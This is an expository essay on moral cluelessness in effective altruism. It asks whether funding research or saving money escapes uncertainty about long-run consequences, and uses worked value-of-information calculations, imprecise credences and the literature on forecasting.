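# Does Gathering Information Escape Cluelessness or Only Relocate It?

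## Cluelessness and the proposal to investigate first

In moral philosophy, cluelessness is the condition of having no justified view on which of two acts has the better total consequences, because nobody can assess their long-run effects. The problem is most serious for consequentialists, who hold that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are, but it affects anyone who gives consequences some moral weight. It has drawn particular attention in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with the money and time they give. A natural reply is that people who cannot tell which act is better should find out more before they act. Critics answer that people will face the same ignorance in the later decisions that the research informs, and that research is itself an act with long-run effects nobody can foresee.

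### One donation and what follows from it

The Against Malaria Foundation pays for insecticide-treated bednets in sub-Saharan Africa. A net costs about $4.50, and in 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that saving the life of a child under five cost about $4,480 on average. Mogensen uses this charity as his main example in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), a working paper that became a journal article in 2021.

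The child who survives may live another sixty years, and evaluators count that benefit but leave out most of its later effects. A surviving child holds people up in the street, starts conversations, and so shifts the timing of other people's days by seconds or minutes. Hilary Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016) that a delay of a few seconds is very likely to change which sperm fertilises an egg. Different people then come into existence, do different things, and affect who exists after them. Over centuries, the total difference between their lives and those of the people they replaced could easily outweigh one child's sixty years.

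James Lenman used this to argue against consequentialism in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000). If the value of an act depends on all of its consequences, and nearly all of them lie in parts of history that nobody knows about, then the aim of producing good consequences gives no guidance. Mogensen illustrates the worry with a German priest's story about his predecessor, Johann Kühberger, who had supposedly saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare apply the argument to Hitler's own actions. If consequentialism were true, it would be almost impossible to tell whether he acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. Since it is not at all hard to tell, the argument goes, consequentialism must be false.

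The distant effects of an act get larger over time, because the number of people whose existence depends on it grows with each generation. Some philosophers have hoped instead that these effects shrink to nothing, and J. J. C. Smart compared them in 1973 to the last ripples on a pond. Others have hoped that the good and bad effects will roughly cancel. Greaves answers with a result about random walks. If each of *n* independent effects adds or subtracts one unit of value with equal chance, the expected size of the total, ignoring its sign, grows with the square root of *n*. It is about 8 units after 100 effects and about 80 after 10,000. Many of the effects cancel, but the remainder is still much larger than a small visible benefit. She concludes that nobody can be justified in being much more than 50% confident that one act will in fact turn out better than another.

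### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves does not think this by itself should trouble anyone, because people who choose under uncertainty can go by expected value. An agent calculates expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by her credence in it (her degree of confidence, from 0 to 1) and adding up the results.

In her example, someone stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. Helping might lead, through a long chain of chance meetings, to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but walking past might do the same through an equally plausible chain. An agent with no reason to favour either story should give them equal credence. Their contributions to expected value then cancel exactly, even though the actual effects almost certainly will not, and the agent can decide based on the old lady's safe crossing. This is simple cluelessness, in which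 the unknown effects of both acts are evidentially symmetric and so plausibly cancel in expectation.

Lenman rejects the step to equal credences because it relies on a principle of indifference (give equal credence to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish), which leads to contradictions. For example, if someone is about to take a book of unknown colour from a shelf, the credence that it is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are ten different colours. Greaves grants that the unrestricted principle is false, but she thinks some restricted version must be true, since statisticians rely on one whenever they begin the analysis of a medical trial from a flat starting assumption. She admits that nobody yet knows how to state the restriction for most cases of interest. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a discussion note on her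 paper, rejects her distinction between the two kinds of case and concludes that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

Her view of the old lady seems right all the same. Bednets are harder. Greaves speaks of complex cluelessness between two acts, A and B, when three conditions hold:

1. There are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of A would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of B.
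2. There are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of B would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of A.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against one another.

Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, but the direction is disputed, because parents may choose to have fewer children when fewer die. Mogensen cites several studies in which the fall in births offsets the deaths averted, and others in which it only partly does. The studies use different methods with different weaknesses, so they are hard to combine. Even if someone settled the question, it would still be unclear whether a larger population is a good thing. More people put more strain on the natural world, but they also produce more inventions, and some philosophers hold that additional good lives are valuable in themselves. Foreign donors who pay for health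 care may also weaken the political pressure on governments to provide it.

Unlike the stories about the old lady, these considerations have no exact counterparts on the other side. The case for overpopulation differs in kind from the case against it and rests on different evidence. No credible principle requires an agent to have a credence of one half in a claim merely because the arguments about it are inconclusive.

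Greaves questions how much this matters. Choosing a degree course, giving up caffeine and going to war meet the same three conditions, yet most people make the first two decisions without anguish. She leaves open whether the donor's distress is excessive or the three conditions fail to identify its real source.

### Sets of probabilities and the maximality rule

On the orthodox view, a clueless agent, like any other agent, has a single credence for each possibility, however she arrived at it, and maximises expected value. Greaves allows that this may be the correct account. The main alternative gives the agent imprecise credences, which are represented by a set of probability functions instead of a single one when the evidence does not fix a single number.

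An agent with a set of probability functions needs a new rule of choice, because which option has the higher expected value may depend on the function used. Under maximality, an option is permissible unless some alternative has higher expected value on every function in the set. Two options are incomparable when each has the higher expected value on some function.

A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose a donation does 1 unit of good for certain. It also changes the far future by 100 units, for the better with probability *p* and for the worse with probability 1 − *p*. Keeping the money changes nothing and scores 0. The evidence allows any *p* from 0.4 to 0.6. The expected value of donating at the two ends of the range is:

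*p* = 0.4: 1 + (0.4 × 100) − (0.6 × 100) = −19
*p* = 0.6: 1 + (0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × 100) = +21

Donating and keeping the money are incomparable, and maximality permits both. If *p* were exactly 0.5, the answer would be +1, as in the simple case, where the choice depends only on the visible benefit. Incomparability differs from a tie, which any small improvement to one option would break. Here, doubling the certain benefit to 2 units only moves the figures to −18 and +22. The benefit would have to exceed 20 units for donating to come out better under every function in the set.

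Mogensen applies the rule to a choice that effective altruists regard as easy, between a charity that provides bednets and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. Peter Singer has objected that saving a life is better than making a wish come true. Mogensen replies that this holds only if all else is equal, which it is not. He argues that, on any reasonable probability function, nearly all of the difference in expected value between the two charities comes from the far future. A change in the risk of human extinction far too small to measure could determine which charity has the higher expected value, and nobody knows whether bednets raise or lower that risk. So at least one function in a reasonable agent's set will favour Make-A-Wish, and the rule permits an agent who cares only about doing good to give to either.

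A priority ranking holds only if every function in the set agrees on the order, which is why Mogensen thinks many published rankings fail. He expects the same result for GiveWell's other top charities. He also doubts that efforts to prevent extinction avoid the problem, since there is little evidence that they achieve their ultimate aims. Focusing on short-term benefits does not help either. In the interview *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Greaves said that cluelessness should lower people's confidence in short-termism as well as in longtermism, the view that effects on the very long run matter most.

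Mogensen hedges this conclusion heavily. He cannot prove that a rational agent's probabilities must spread so widely, so he relies on intuition. He claims only that nobody can rule out maximality, and he is inclined to believe the usual rankings. His result also covers only a choice between two charities. A third charity might beat Make-A-Wish on every function even though the Against Malaria Foundation does not, and maximality would then forbid giving to Make-A-Wish.

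Some philosophers reject imprecise credences altogether. Adam Elga, in "Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp" (2010), imagines an agent who knows she will be offered two bets in quick succession. One pays $15 if some claim is false and costs $10 if it is true, while the other reverses the terms. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Yet if her probabilities for the claim run from below 0.4 to above 0.6, each bet has a negative expected value on some probability function in her set, and maximality lets her turn down both. This is a real problem for imprecise credences. A defender can reply that a series of choices may be irrational even when each choice in it is permissible, and can ask where the single number for the long-run effects of bednets is supposed to come from. The dispute matters for the value of research because an agent with sharp credences always has some best guess to improve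 on, and her cluelessness becomes ordinary uncertainty.

By contrast, *Brief notes on key limitations*, a 2024 critique, argues that Mogensen understates how deep the uncertainty is by leaving out some of the things people are most clueless about. Anthony DiGiovanni has built a separate argument on unawareness, which means not having conceived of some relevant possibilities, or having conceived of them only coarsely. For example, a donor in 1800 could not have given any probability, sharp or imprecise, to effects that depended on technologies nobody had yet imagined.

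### The research-first reply

If the problem is a lack of knowledge, the obvious remedy is to learn more. According to the research-first reply, a clueless agent should therefore fund or do research, or save resources until people know more, before choosing among direct interventions.

Nick Bostrom presented an influential version of the proposal to investigate first at an effective altruism conference in Oxford. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) describes a hiker who is calculating how much water to pour away so that she can travel faster when she notices that the magnet in her compass has come loose, which makes her calculations irrelevant. He calls such a discovery a crucial consideration, meaning one that would overturn a conclusion about where to direct effort rather than only refine it. Several can follow one another. A citizen plans to vote for the better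 candidate, then reflects that one vote almost never decides an election, then that the stakes are high enough to make up for the long odds. But a close election means that about half of the voters picked the wrong candidate, or that the candidates are about equally good, so perhaps her own judgment is worth little too. Each step reverses the advice of the one before. Bostrom suspects that people who try to do the most good for the whole future will meet more of these reversals than people who want a career and a healthy family, because billions of people have already tested ways of getting the latter. His suggested remedies include acting cautiously, investing in more analysis, and building up civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely.

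The economist Robin Hanson and the researcher Paul Christiano emphasized saving. They argued that a donor who sees no good way to help the far future today can keep the money until one appears. Christiano thought that the most serious threats to human survival probably lie ahead, so opportunities to address them may lie ahead too, and a donor can build up money and other forms of capacity in the meantime. Greaves and William MacAskill later included research in their case for longtermism. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, which Greaves directed, put this reply into practice by studying how to do the most good. Its *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) lists cluelessness first among the epistemic challenges.

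The regress objection to all of these proposals is that research only passes cluelessness on to the later decisions it informs. Suppose ten years of work establish that saving children's lives slows population growth. The donor now needs to know whether slower growth is good over thousands of years, and she is no better placed to judge that than she was to judge the bednets. Saving money to spend later has the same problem. A larger fund gives more power to whoever eventually spends it, and if those people are as clueless as the donor is now, they can make a larger mistake.

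The objection combines three questions that need separate answers. The first is whether findings can settle later choices. In the calculation above, donating is better on every function once the whole range for *p* lies above 0.495. A study that moved the range to between 0.5 and 0.6 would settle the choice. One that narrowed it to between 0.45 and 0.55 would leave the donor still unable to choose, although she would have learned just as much by any ordinary measure.

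Whether the donor is clueless about the overall effects of the inquiry itself is a separate question. A study might settle her choice and still do more harm than good if other people use its results in ways she never intended.

The remaining question is when to stop investigating. Money spent on studies can't be spent on bed nets, but Bostrom saw no reason to think that the step where a person happens to stop deliberating is the last one.

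## How investigating could be worth more than acting now

A house buyer may hire a surveyor even though the surveyor will probably find nothing wrong. Whether the survey is worth its fee depends on what she would do with a bad report. Decision theorists use the same reasoning to calculate the value of any inquiry, and the case for the research-first reply starts from that value.

The value of information is the expected value of choosing after learning something, minus the expected value of choosing now:

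Value of information = Σₖ P(eₖ) × maxₐ EV(a | eₖ) − maxₐ EV(a)

Here e₁, e₂, … are the possible findings, and P(eₖ) is the agent's present credence that the inquiry will produce finding eₖ. EV(a | eₖ) is the expected value of act *a* once she has learned eₖ. In the first part of the formula she picks the best act for each finding separately, while in the second she has to pick a single act for all of them.

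### A worked example

Suppose a donor is considering a programme whose total effects, including those on the far future, are worth either +100 or −100. Doing nothing is worth 0. Her credence that the programme is good is 0.55, so the expected value of acting now is (0.55 × 100) − (0.45 × 100) = 10. If she had to choose today, she should fund it, even though there is a 45% chance that it would do serious harm.

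She could first commission a study that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the programme is good or bad. There are four possible outcomes:

| The programme is | The study's finding | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| good | favourable | 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44 |
| bad | favourable | 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09 |
| good | unfavourable | 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11 |
| bad | unfavourable | 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36 |

A favourable finding has a probability of 0.53. It would raise her credence that the programme is good to 0.44 / 0.53, or about 0.83, and the programme would then be worth about 66. An unfavourable finding would lower her credence to about 0.23 and the programme's value to about −53, so she would do nothing and get 0. Studying first is therefore worth 0.53 × 66, which is 35. That is 25 more than acting now, so she should be willing to give up to 25 units for the study.

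The whole gain comes from the cases in which the study stops the donor. An unfavourable finding keeps her from going ahead with a programme that, given what the study found, was worth −53. Tomasik (2007), in *Expected value of information*, warns that loosely defining the value of information as the change in expected value before and after learning can mislead. Under that definition, the unfavourable finding looks like a loss because it lowers her expected value from 10 to 0.

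The figure of 25 depends on how accurate the study is. A perfect study would be worth 45, while one that is right 60% of the time would be worth 5. A study that is right 55% of the time would be worth nothing, because she would fund the programme whatever it found. The value also depends on her starting credence. If she were already 90% confident in the programme, even the 80% study would be worth nothing, because it could not change her decision. The 80% study would be worth the most, 30, if her starting credence were exactly 0.5.

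Research looks attractive to someone who cannot tell whether an act is good or bad because she is close to the point where a finding is most likely to change her choice, and the stakes are very large. If the programme's possible benefits and harms were both ten thousand times larger, the study would be worth ten thousand times as much.

The example generously assumes that the study's result is about the programme's *total* value. Real studies measure things like birth rates.

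### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that the example generalizes. If evidence is free, the expected value of looking at it and then choosing is never lower than that of choosing now, and it is higher if the evidence might change the choice. Whatever the agent learns, she can still do what she would have done anyway, so her best act after each finding is at least as good as her original one, and this also holds on average across findings. Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note left unpublished when he died in 1930, had already proved that free information is worth having in expectation. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to another early version of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

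The theorem is about expectations and does not guarantee a good result. In the example, there is an 11% chance that the study leads the donor to decide against a good programme. The theorem also requires that the evidence cost nothing, that gathering it remove no options, and that the inquiry itself not affect whatever makes the acts good or bad. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion clearly false when it is stated without such conditions.

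Good also assumed an agent who has a single probability function, maximises expected value, and updates by conditionalization, which means that when she learns a finding, she adopts the credences she previously had on the supposition that it was true. Paul Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to agents whose evidence is uncertain. Good's result does not extend to agents with imprecise credences under the plausible decision rules considered in *Can free evidence be bad?*, so the donors for whom cluelessness is worst cannot simply rely on it.

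### The meta-option argument

In their 2019 working paper *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill apply this reasoning to philanthropy. They imagine a donor, Shivani, who wants to spend $10,000 in whatever way would most improve the world. They believe that some ways of helping the far future already have a higher expected value than the best ways of helping people now, such as providing bednets. But the evidence for each is thin, and a reasonable donor might not be convinced by any of them. They argue that she should still not settle for bednets, because she also has the "meta-option" of funding research into the other options.

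The argument needs five premises:

1. On Shivani's present credences, no particular attempt to improve the far future has a higher expected value than the best short-term option.
2. It is highly likely that, given enough further information, at least one such attempt would have a much higher expected value than the best short-term option, although she cannot yet tell which.
3. Research that she can fund would supply enough of this information.
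4. Later philanthropists would take due note of the results.
5. The research would have no other effects bad enough to cancel the gain.

So funding research could easily be worth more, by her present credences, than the best short-term option. This conclusion depends on two assumptions that Greaves and MacAskill do not spell out: that affordable research can supply the information, and that the research has no large side effects.

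The regress objection challenges the claims that more information would make one option clearly best and that some feasible research would provide that information. It is consistent with Shivani's starting point, since she begins with no favourite option.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) revised the paper under the same title, and it later became a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. The 2021 version replaces Shivani with a whole society and adds governments to those who must heed the results. It also presents saving money for later as a complementary strategy.

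One of the paper's examples shows how research might help a donor choose. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that finding the remaining large asteroids near Earth would cost up to $1.2 billion. If the expected number of future people is 10²⁴, each $100 of this spending adds 300,000 lives on average. If the number is 10¹⁸, it adds 0.3 lives, and if it is 10¹⁴, only 0.00003. Bednets save about 0.025 lives per $100 in the near term. So the better choice depends on the expected number of future people, and a donor who learned more about it might change her mind. But this comparison is based on the assumption that preventing human extinction is good, so only the amount of good is in doubt. A better estimate of the number of future people would not help a clueless donor find out whether her act does good or harm.

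The proviso about later actors greatly affects how much a study is worth. If there is only a 10% chance that anyone will heed the study in the worked example, and people will otherwise fund the programme as before, the study is worth 2.5 units instead of 25. Taking *due* note also means trusting a study only as far as its quality warrants. If the study is no better than a coin toss and later donors follow its conclusion without checking how good it is, their choices will be worth 5 units on average, whereas ignoring it and funding the programme would have been worth 10.

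Greaves and MacAskill conclude that a critic needs very strong claims to deny that society can do much for the far future. The critic must hold that every option now available has a negligible effect on the far future's expected value, and must be near-certain that no better option will arise later and that no research could discover one. They think it unlikely that all of this is true.

This is a good reply to someone who thinks the far future is beyond anyone's influence. By ordinary expected-value reasoning, even a 1% chance of discovering an act that does a million units of good is worth 10,000 units. It is a weaker reply to someone who is clueless. She agrees that acts have enormous effects on the far future, and she may well agree that some available act would be hugely beneficial, but she doubts that anyone could identify it. Without being nearly certain that research will fail, she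 can decline to say whether it is more likely to lead later donors to a good option or to a bad one that they mistake for good.

In the online discussion thread *Thoughts on "The Case for Strong Longtermism"*, MichaelA (2021) called the meta-option one of the strongest arguments for at least doing the research. Someone replied that it might be too hard ever to identify a robustly good option in advance, because nobody gets useful feedback on long-run effects. The answer in the thread was that it was too early to give up, since only somewhere between 50 and 1,000 people had done serious work on identifying the best options, and fewer had tested the case for longtermism itself. That is a fair point about a young field, and it would justify a trial period of research even for someone who expected it to fail, provided the trial did no harm.

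### Cluelessness as a fragile best guess

Gregory Lewis goes further and argues that the prospect of learning more distinguishes complex cluelessness from the simple kind. In his view, people should form a single best guess even about something as obscure as the long-run effect of economic growth. They can then ask how easily that guess would change. A credence of one half that a fair coin will land heads is resilient, because more thought about the coin will not shift it. The same credence that an unfamiliar country will hold an election next year is fragile, because a minute's reading could move it close to 0 or 1.

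Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, puts the remote effects of trivial acts in the resilient group. Some way of moving one's arms might prevent the most hurricanes, but there is no point in looking for it because nobody will ever find out which it is. The effects that make bednets hard to assess, by contrast, could be worth investigating. Suppose a donor thinks about them for a few minutes and concludes that, as far as she can tell, they balance out exactly. Lewis thinks her mistake is stopping so soon, not giving a number. If she had reached the same answer after a thousand years of work, Lewis thinks she should act on it.

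The hard questions therefore deserve the most study. Lewis would choose what to investigate by taking how much a question matters to an act's total value and multiplying it by how much a given effort would improve the answer. It is easier to find out how many deaths bednets prevent than how population size affects technological progress, but the second question affects the total so much more that he thinks the next hour of work should go there. He believes effective altruists have spent too much of their effort on the easier questions.

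He expects an hour, a week or a decade of thought to change his estimate of whether growth in poorer countries is good in the long run, but to reduce his uncertainty only a little. The obstacles he describes elsewhere in the essay explain why. The evidence bears on the question only through long chains of doubtful, interacting inferences. An overlooked consideration may matter more than all the known ones. No long-run forecast can yet be checked against its outcome, so there is no track record for judging forecasting methods.

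A guess can move a good deal while the uncertainty around it hardly shrinks. In the online discussion of his essay, Lewis gave figures that help to explain this. Suppose a donation to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, does 1 unit of visible good and also affects the risk of conflict. The donor's best guess for this second effect is 0, with a standard deviation of 10 units. Lewis says that if an hour's thought would move the guess by 2 units on average, the hour would be well spent.

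Suppose the hour moves the donor's estimate by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 2. Her remaining uncertainty is √(10² − 2²), or about 9.8, only 2% less than before. But her estimate for the whole donation started at just +1, so there is about a 31% chance that it will end up below zero and she will keep her money. On average, the hour is worth about 0.4 units, or two-fifths of the donation's visible good.

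This arithmetic counts each change in the estimate as an improvement, which needs an argument, because people can change their minds for years without getting closer to the truth. Lewis relies on evidence from geopolitical forecasting. In December 2017, without looking into any country's politics, he gave a 10% chance that another member state would schedule a referendum on leaving the European Union or the eurozone before 2019, and none did. Across all his questions, his average Brier score (a measure of error, so lower is better) was about 0.23, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster. He adds that forecasters tend to become more accurate when they revise their estimates in response to new information.

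One commenter objected that answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, a better score than the median forecaster's. The commenter seems to have confused two scales. Lewis scored 0.02 on the referendum question, which is twice the squared error of a 10% forecast, so his scores must count the error on both "yes" and "no". On that scale, answering 50% every time scores 0.5, and the forecasters did much better. The real weakness of the comparison is that forecasters find out within months or a few years whether they were right, while nobody has found out whether a larger population is good for the next ten thousand years.

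Another commenter saw no reason to study the long-run effects of bednets. Someone who became convinced that economic growth is the best way to help the far future should look for the charity that does most for growth, and it would be a strange coincidence if that were one chosen for preventing malaria. Someone who thinks the far future can't be predicted will ignore the study. Either way, the study has no value because it won't change what anyone does. Lewis agreed that the Against Malaria Foundation was unlikely to be the best choice for a longtermist and said he had used it only as an illustration. The objection to studying bednets is sound, but it doesn't weaken the case for studying growth itself.

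Others questioned whether complex cluelessness is always fragile. One commenter suggested that even after millions of years of work, people might remain unsure which beings are conscious, or how many headaches are as bad as an episode of torture. These would be cases of complex cluelessness in which research may not help. The commenter added that a donor cannot treat these cases as ties. If giving to A ties with giving to B, and giving to B ties with giving twice as much to A, then doubling the gift to A makes no difference, which the donor does not believe. Lewis replied that the donor should give each option a precise estimate, which need not produce a tie, and stick to it even if she expects to learn nothing more. The commenter thought any such number would be arbitrary.

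Lewis accepts that the questions he wants people to study might prove hopeless. There may be no reliable ways to influence the far future, or researchers may find an apparently endless series of crucial considerations like Bostrom's. In either case, he would respond as he does to simple cluelessness, with rough indifference to the long-run effects.

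## The regress objection: whether findings can settle later choices

Lewis would fall back on indifference only after researchers had tried and failed to answer the hard questions. Critics who press the regress objection think donors can predict that failure before the research starts. In the discussion thread *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, Pablo Stafforini (2019) defended saving money for later, and another contributor asked, "if we are clueless today, why will we be less clueless in the future?"

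The same question applies to research, and the argument behind it has three premises:

1. A finding has value only through the later choices it informs.
2. Those choices have long-run effects that nobody can assess.
3. If nobody can assess the effects of a choice, nobody can assess the value of a finding that informs it.
4. So nobody can assess the value of the finding.

Premise 1 leaves out the pleasure of knowing things and any side effects of the research, but a donor who wants to do good can grant it for now. The problem is that "assess" is ambiguous. If it means knowing how a choice will turn out, nobody can assess any choice, and premise 3 is false, because a walker can sensibly value a weather forecast without knowing how her walk will go. If it means having a justified expectation, premise 3 is more plausible, but premise 2 needs an argument, because the finding might be what gives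 people that expectation.

### Why precise probabilities stop the regress

An agent with a single probability function has an expectation about everything, including choices she has not made yet. In the earlier example, a favourable finding still left a 17% chance that the programme was harmful, and the donor might never learn whether it was. That risk does not lower the study's value of 25 units, because the calculation already includes it. The study has value if her later choice is better on average by the credences she has today, even if that choice remains uncertain.

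Adding more steps makes no difference. If her study leads to a second, and that one to a third, she can work out the expected value of the last choice for each possible finding, then work backwards to the present, averaging over the possible findings at each step.

Research can still be worthless to her. Suppose that the programme affects the far future only by changing the size of the population, that it is equally likely to raise or lower it, and that the result is worth +100 or −100 as before. A perfect study would reveal whether the programme raises or lowers the population. If her credence that a larger population is good is 0.6, she will fund the programme when it raises the population, with an expected value of 20, and do nothing when it lowers it, so the study is worth 10. If her credence is exactly 0.5, the study is worth nothing, because she will be indifferent whatever she learns.

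This seems to support the critic only if we consider the first study alone. A second perfect study could establish whether a larger population is good. It would also be worth nothing by itself, because she would not know whether the programme raises or lowers population, but the two studies together are worth 50. It is therefore a mistake to judge research one study at a time, because a finding that leaves the next decision just as unclear may be valuable when combined with another.

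For the objection to work, a critic must either deny that the donor should have precise probabilities or claim that no evidence will ever bear on the whole question. Halstead, another contributor to Stafforini's thread, rejected the first option because he thought credences should be precise. He also thought that arguments for cluelessness amount only to the familiar points that the world is complicated and that people should think carefully before acting. In a June 2026 summary of his argument from unawareness, DiGiovanni answers that the problem is that any particular number would be arbitrary, not that picking one is hard.

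### The same study with imprecise credences

Suppose, then, that the donor's evidence allows any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 that the programme is good. Funding it now is worth between −60 and +60, so it is incomparable with doing nothing. Call the probability *p*. If a study is right with probability *q*, and she funds the programme only after a favourable finding, the expected value of that plan is

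100*pq* − 100(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 100(*p* + *q* − 1).

The table gives the results for three levels of accuracy. She updates every function in her set by conditionalization.

| Study is right | *p* after a favourable finding | *p* after an unfavourable finding | Value of following the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.27 to 0.86 | 0.14 to 0.73 | −20 to +40 |
| 80% of the time | 0.50 to 0.94 | 0.06 to 0.50 | 0 to +60 |
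| 90% of the time | 0.69 to 0.97 | 0.03 to 0.31 | +10 to +70 |

With the 60% study, her range includes one half whatever the result, so she will be no more able to choose than before. Following the study is incomparable with both doing nothing and funding the programme at once. The regress objection is correct here. The study is real evidence, and an agent with a credence of exactly 0.5 would give up to 10 units for it, but it gives this donor no reason to prefer studying.

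The 90% study settles her choice whichever result it gives, and following it is better than doing nothing on every function. Following it is also better than funding the programme now. The two ranges of values overlap, but the options have to be compared function by function, and on each function the study is better by 100(0.9 − *p*), which is 70 units when *p* is 0.2 and 10 units when *p* is 0.8.

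The likelihood ratio of a favourable finding is its probability if the programme is good divided by its probability if the programme is bad. Multiplying the old odds that the programme is good by this ratio gives the new odds. The most pessimistic function in the set starts at odds of 1 to 4, so the ratio must exceed 4 before that function favours the programme. In general, if the lowest probability in the set is *p*₀, a favourable finding settles the choice only if its likelihood ratio exceeds (1 − *p*₀)/*p*₀. A study that is right 80% of the time has a ratio of exactly 4, so a favourable finding from it falls just short of settling the choice.

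Weak studies can be enough when combined. A 60% study has a ratio of 1.5, and since 1.5³ is about 3.4 and 1.5⁴ about 5.1, the donor needs four more favourable results than unfavourable ones, if the studies are independent. If she keeps commissioning studies until one side leads by four, she will need about 13 on average and will reach the right answer about 84% of the time. That accuracy is enough to beat doing nothing on every function, but at the pessimistic end the gain is only 3.5 units before subtracting the cost of the studies.

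A wider range takes longer to settle. If the donor's probabilities run from 0.01 to 0.99, the ratio must exceed 99, which requires a lead of twelve and about 59 studies on average. If they cover everything between 0 and 1, which is total ignorance in the technical sense, no amount of evidence can settle the choice. However strong a finding is, some probability function in the set starts close enough to zero to stay below one half afterwards, and the range after updating is the same as before.

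The regress objection is decisive if someone is totally ignorant, but few people's evidence leaves them in that position. Mogensen's argument does not depend on total ignorance, since a range as narrow as 0.4 to 0.6 can make two options incomparable. With that range, a likelihood ratio just above 1.5 would settle the choice, so two favourable studies that are each 60% accurate would be enough.

### A small chance of a decisive finding

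*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, an online essay, replies that if people could in principle stop being clueless about some kinds of action, they should sometimes be justified in taking steps to do so. The 60% study shows that this doesn't follow if any research at all counts as such a step. But a version of the reply works even for research that will probably fail.

Suppose a study has an 88% chance of being inconclusive, whether the programme is good or bad. If the programme is good, the study has a 10% chance of a strongly favourable finding and a 2% chance of a strongly unfavourable one. If the programme is bad, these two chances are reversed. A strong finding therefore has a likelihood ratio of 5, which is enough to settle the choice when the probability that the programme is good ranges from 0.2 to 0.8.

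The donor could plan to fund the programme only if the finding is strongly favourable. This plan is worth 0.4 units when *p* is 0.2 and 7.6 when *p* is 0.8, so it beats doing nothing on every function. She could also plan to fund the programme *unless* the finding is strongly unfavourable, and that plan beats funding it now by at least 0.4 units on every function. If the study is free, maximality therefore rules out both of her original options. She has to do the study, even though she will probably be just as clueless afterwards about whether to fund the programme.

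The guarantee is fragile because it holds only if the study costs no more than 0.4 units and the donor keeps to her plan after an inconclusive result. Maximality lets her keep to it, since both options are still permissible at that point, but anyone else who inherits the decision need not follow the plan.

Still, the critic now has to show that researchers could never find anything decisive, or that the chance of it is too low to justify even a small cost. Either claim is much stronger than the claim that research on the far future will usually leave people clueless.

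### Evidence that could be strong enough

A likelihood ratio above 4 means that the finding is more than four times as likely if the programme's *total* effects are good as it is if they are bad. Medical researchers often obtain stronger evidence by giving a treatment to some patients and comparing them with others, but no one can run such a trial on effects that take ten thousand years. In a passage that Stafforini quotes, Mogensen denies that we can expect good evidence of this kind. He notes that the idea of deliberately improving civilisation's future arguably took hold only with the Enlightenment writers Condorcet and Godwin, so even the oldest attempts have had little more than two centuries to show results. Donors have to rely on intuitive conjectures, which have a poor record in areas where researchers can check them.

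Researchers can study shorter links, such as the effect of child survival on births or of growth on conflict, and then reason from one to the next. But reliability falls quickly as links are added. If each link is 90% reliable and errors are independent, a conclusion that depends on two links is right 82% of the time, counting the cases in which two errors cancel, and its likelihood ratio is about 4.6. With three links, the figures are about 76% and 3.1, which is too weak for a range of 0.2 to 0.8. If each link were 95% reliable, the donor could rely on a chain of at most four links.

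Doing more studies of the same sort may not help either, because they can share a flaw. If there is a 5% chance that the method used in all the 60% studies produces favourable results whatever the truth is, four favourable results have a combined ratio of about 2.3, less than half of what it would be if the studies were independent. Longer unbroken runs are even less convincing, because they are stronger evidence that the method is flawed. No unbroken run of favourable results, however long, would reach a ratio of 4. For research into the far future, 5% seems a low estimate of the chance that everyone is making the same mistake.

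The essay on complete cluelessness raises the fair question of why learning, which works in much the same way in many fields, should stop working when the aim is to benefit everyone impartially. DiGiovanni answers that people can trust their judgment about a problem when they have a good understanding of the mechanisms and a record of success with similar problems. He thinks that people trying to benefit everyone, everywhere and for all time have neither, and that they have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions. This is a good reason to expect weak evidence, but it doesn't establish that all future evidence will be weak. How weak it is depends partly on how well people can forecast over long periods.

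### The record of long-range forecasts

Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* reviews the reasons for pessimism about long-term forecasting. Experts on politics and economics often forecast poorly, in some settings hardly better than chance. In studies that compare short-term and long-term forecasts, accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens, and one 2013 review concluded that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses. Small differences in the starting state of a complex system, such as the weather, can also grow into large ones.

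Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied expert forecasts since the 1980s, wrote with Dan Gardner in 2015 that his experts' accuracy had declined toward chance for forecasts five years ahead. Tarsney thinks Tetlock may have been too pessimistic about his results, since accuracy stayed significantly above chance. This matters for the regress objection because many independent inquiries that are each slightly better than chance could eventually settle a choice, whereas an inquiry no better than chance has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is useless however often researchers repeat it.

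In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) analysed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose matters that rarely change, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. The researchers conclude that predictability tends to fall with time, but faster for some things than for others.

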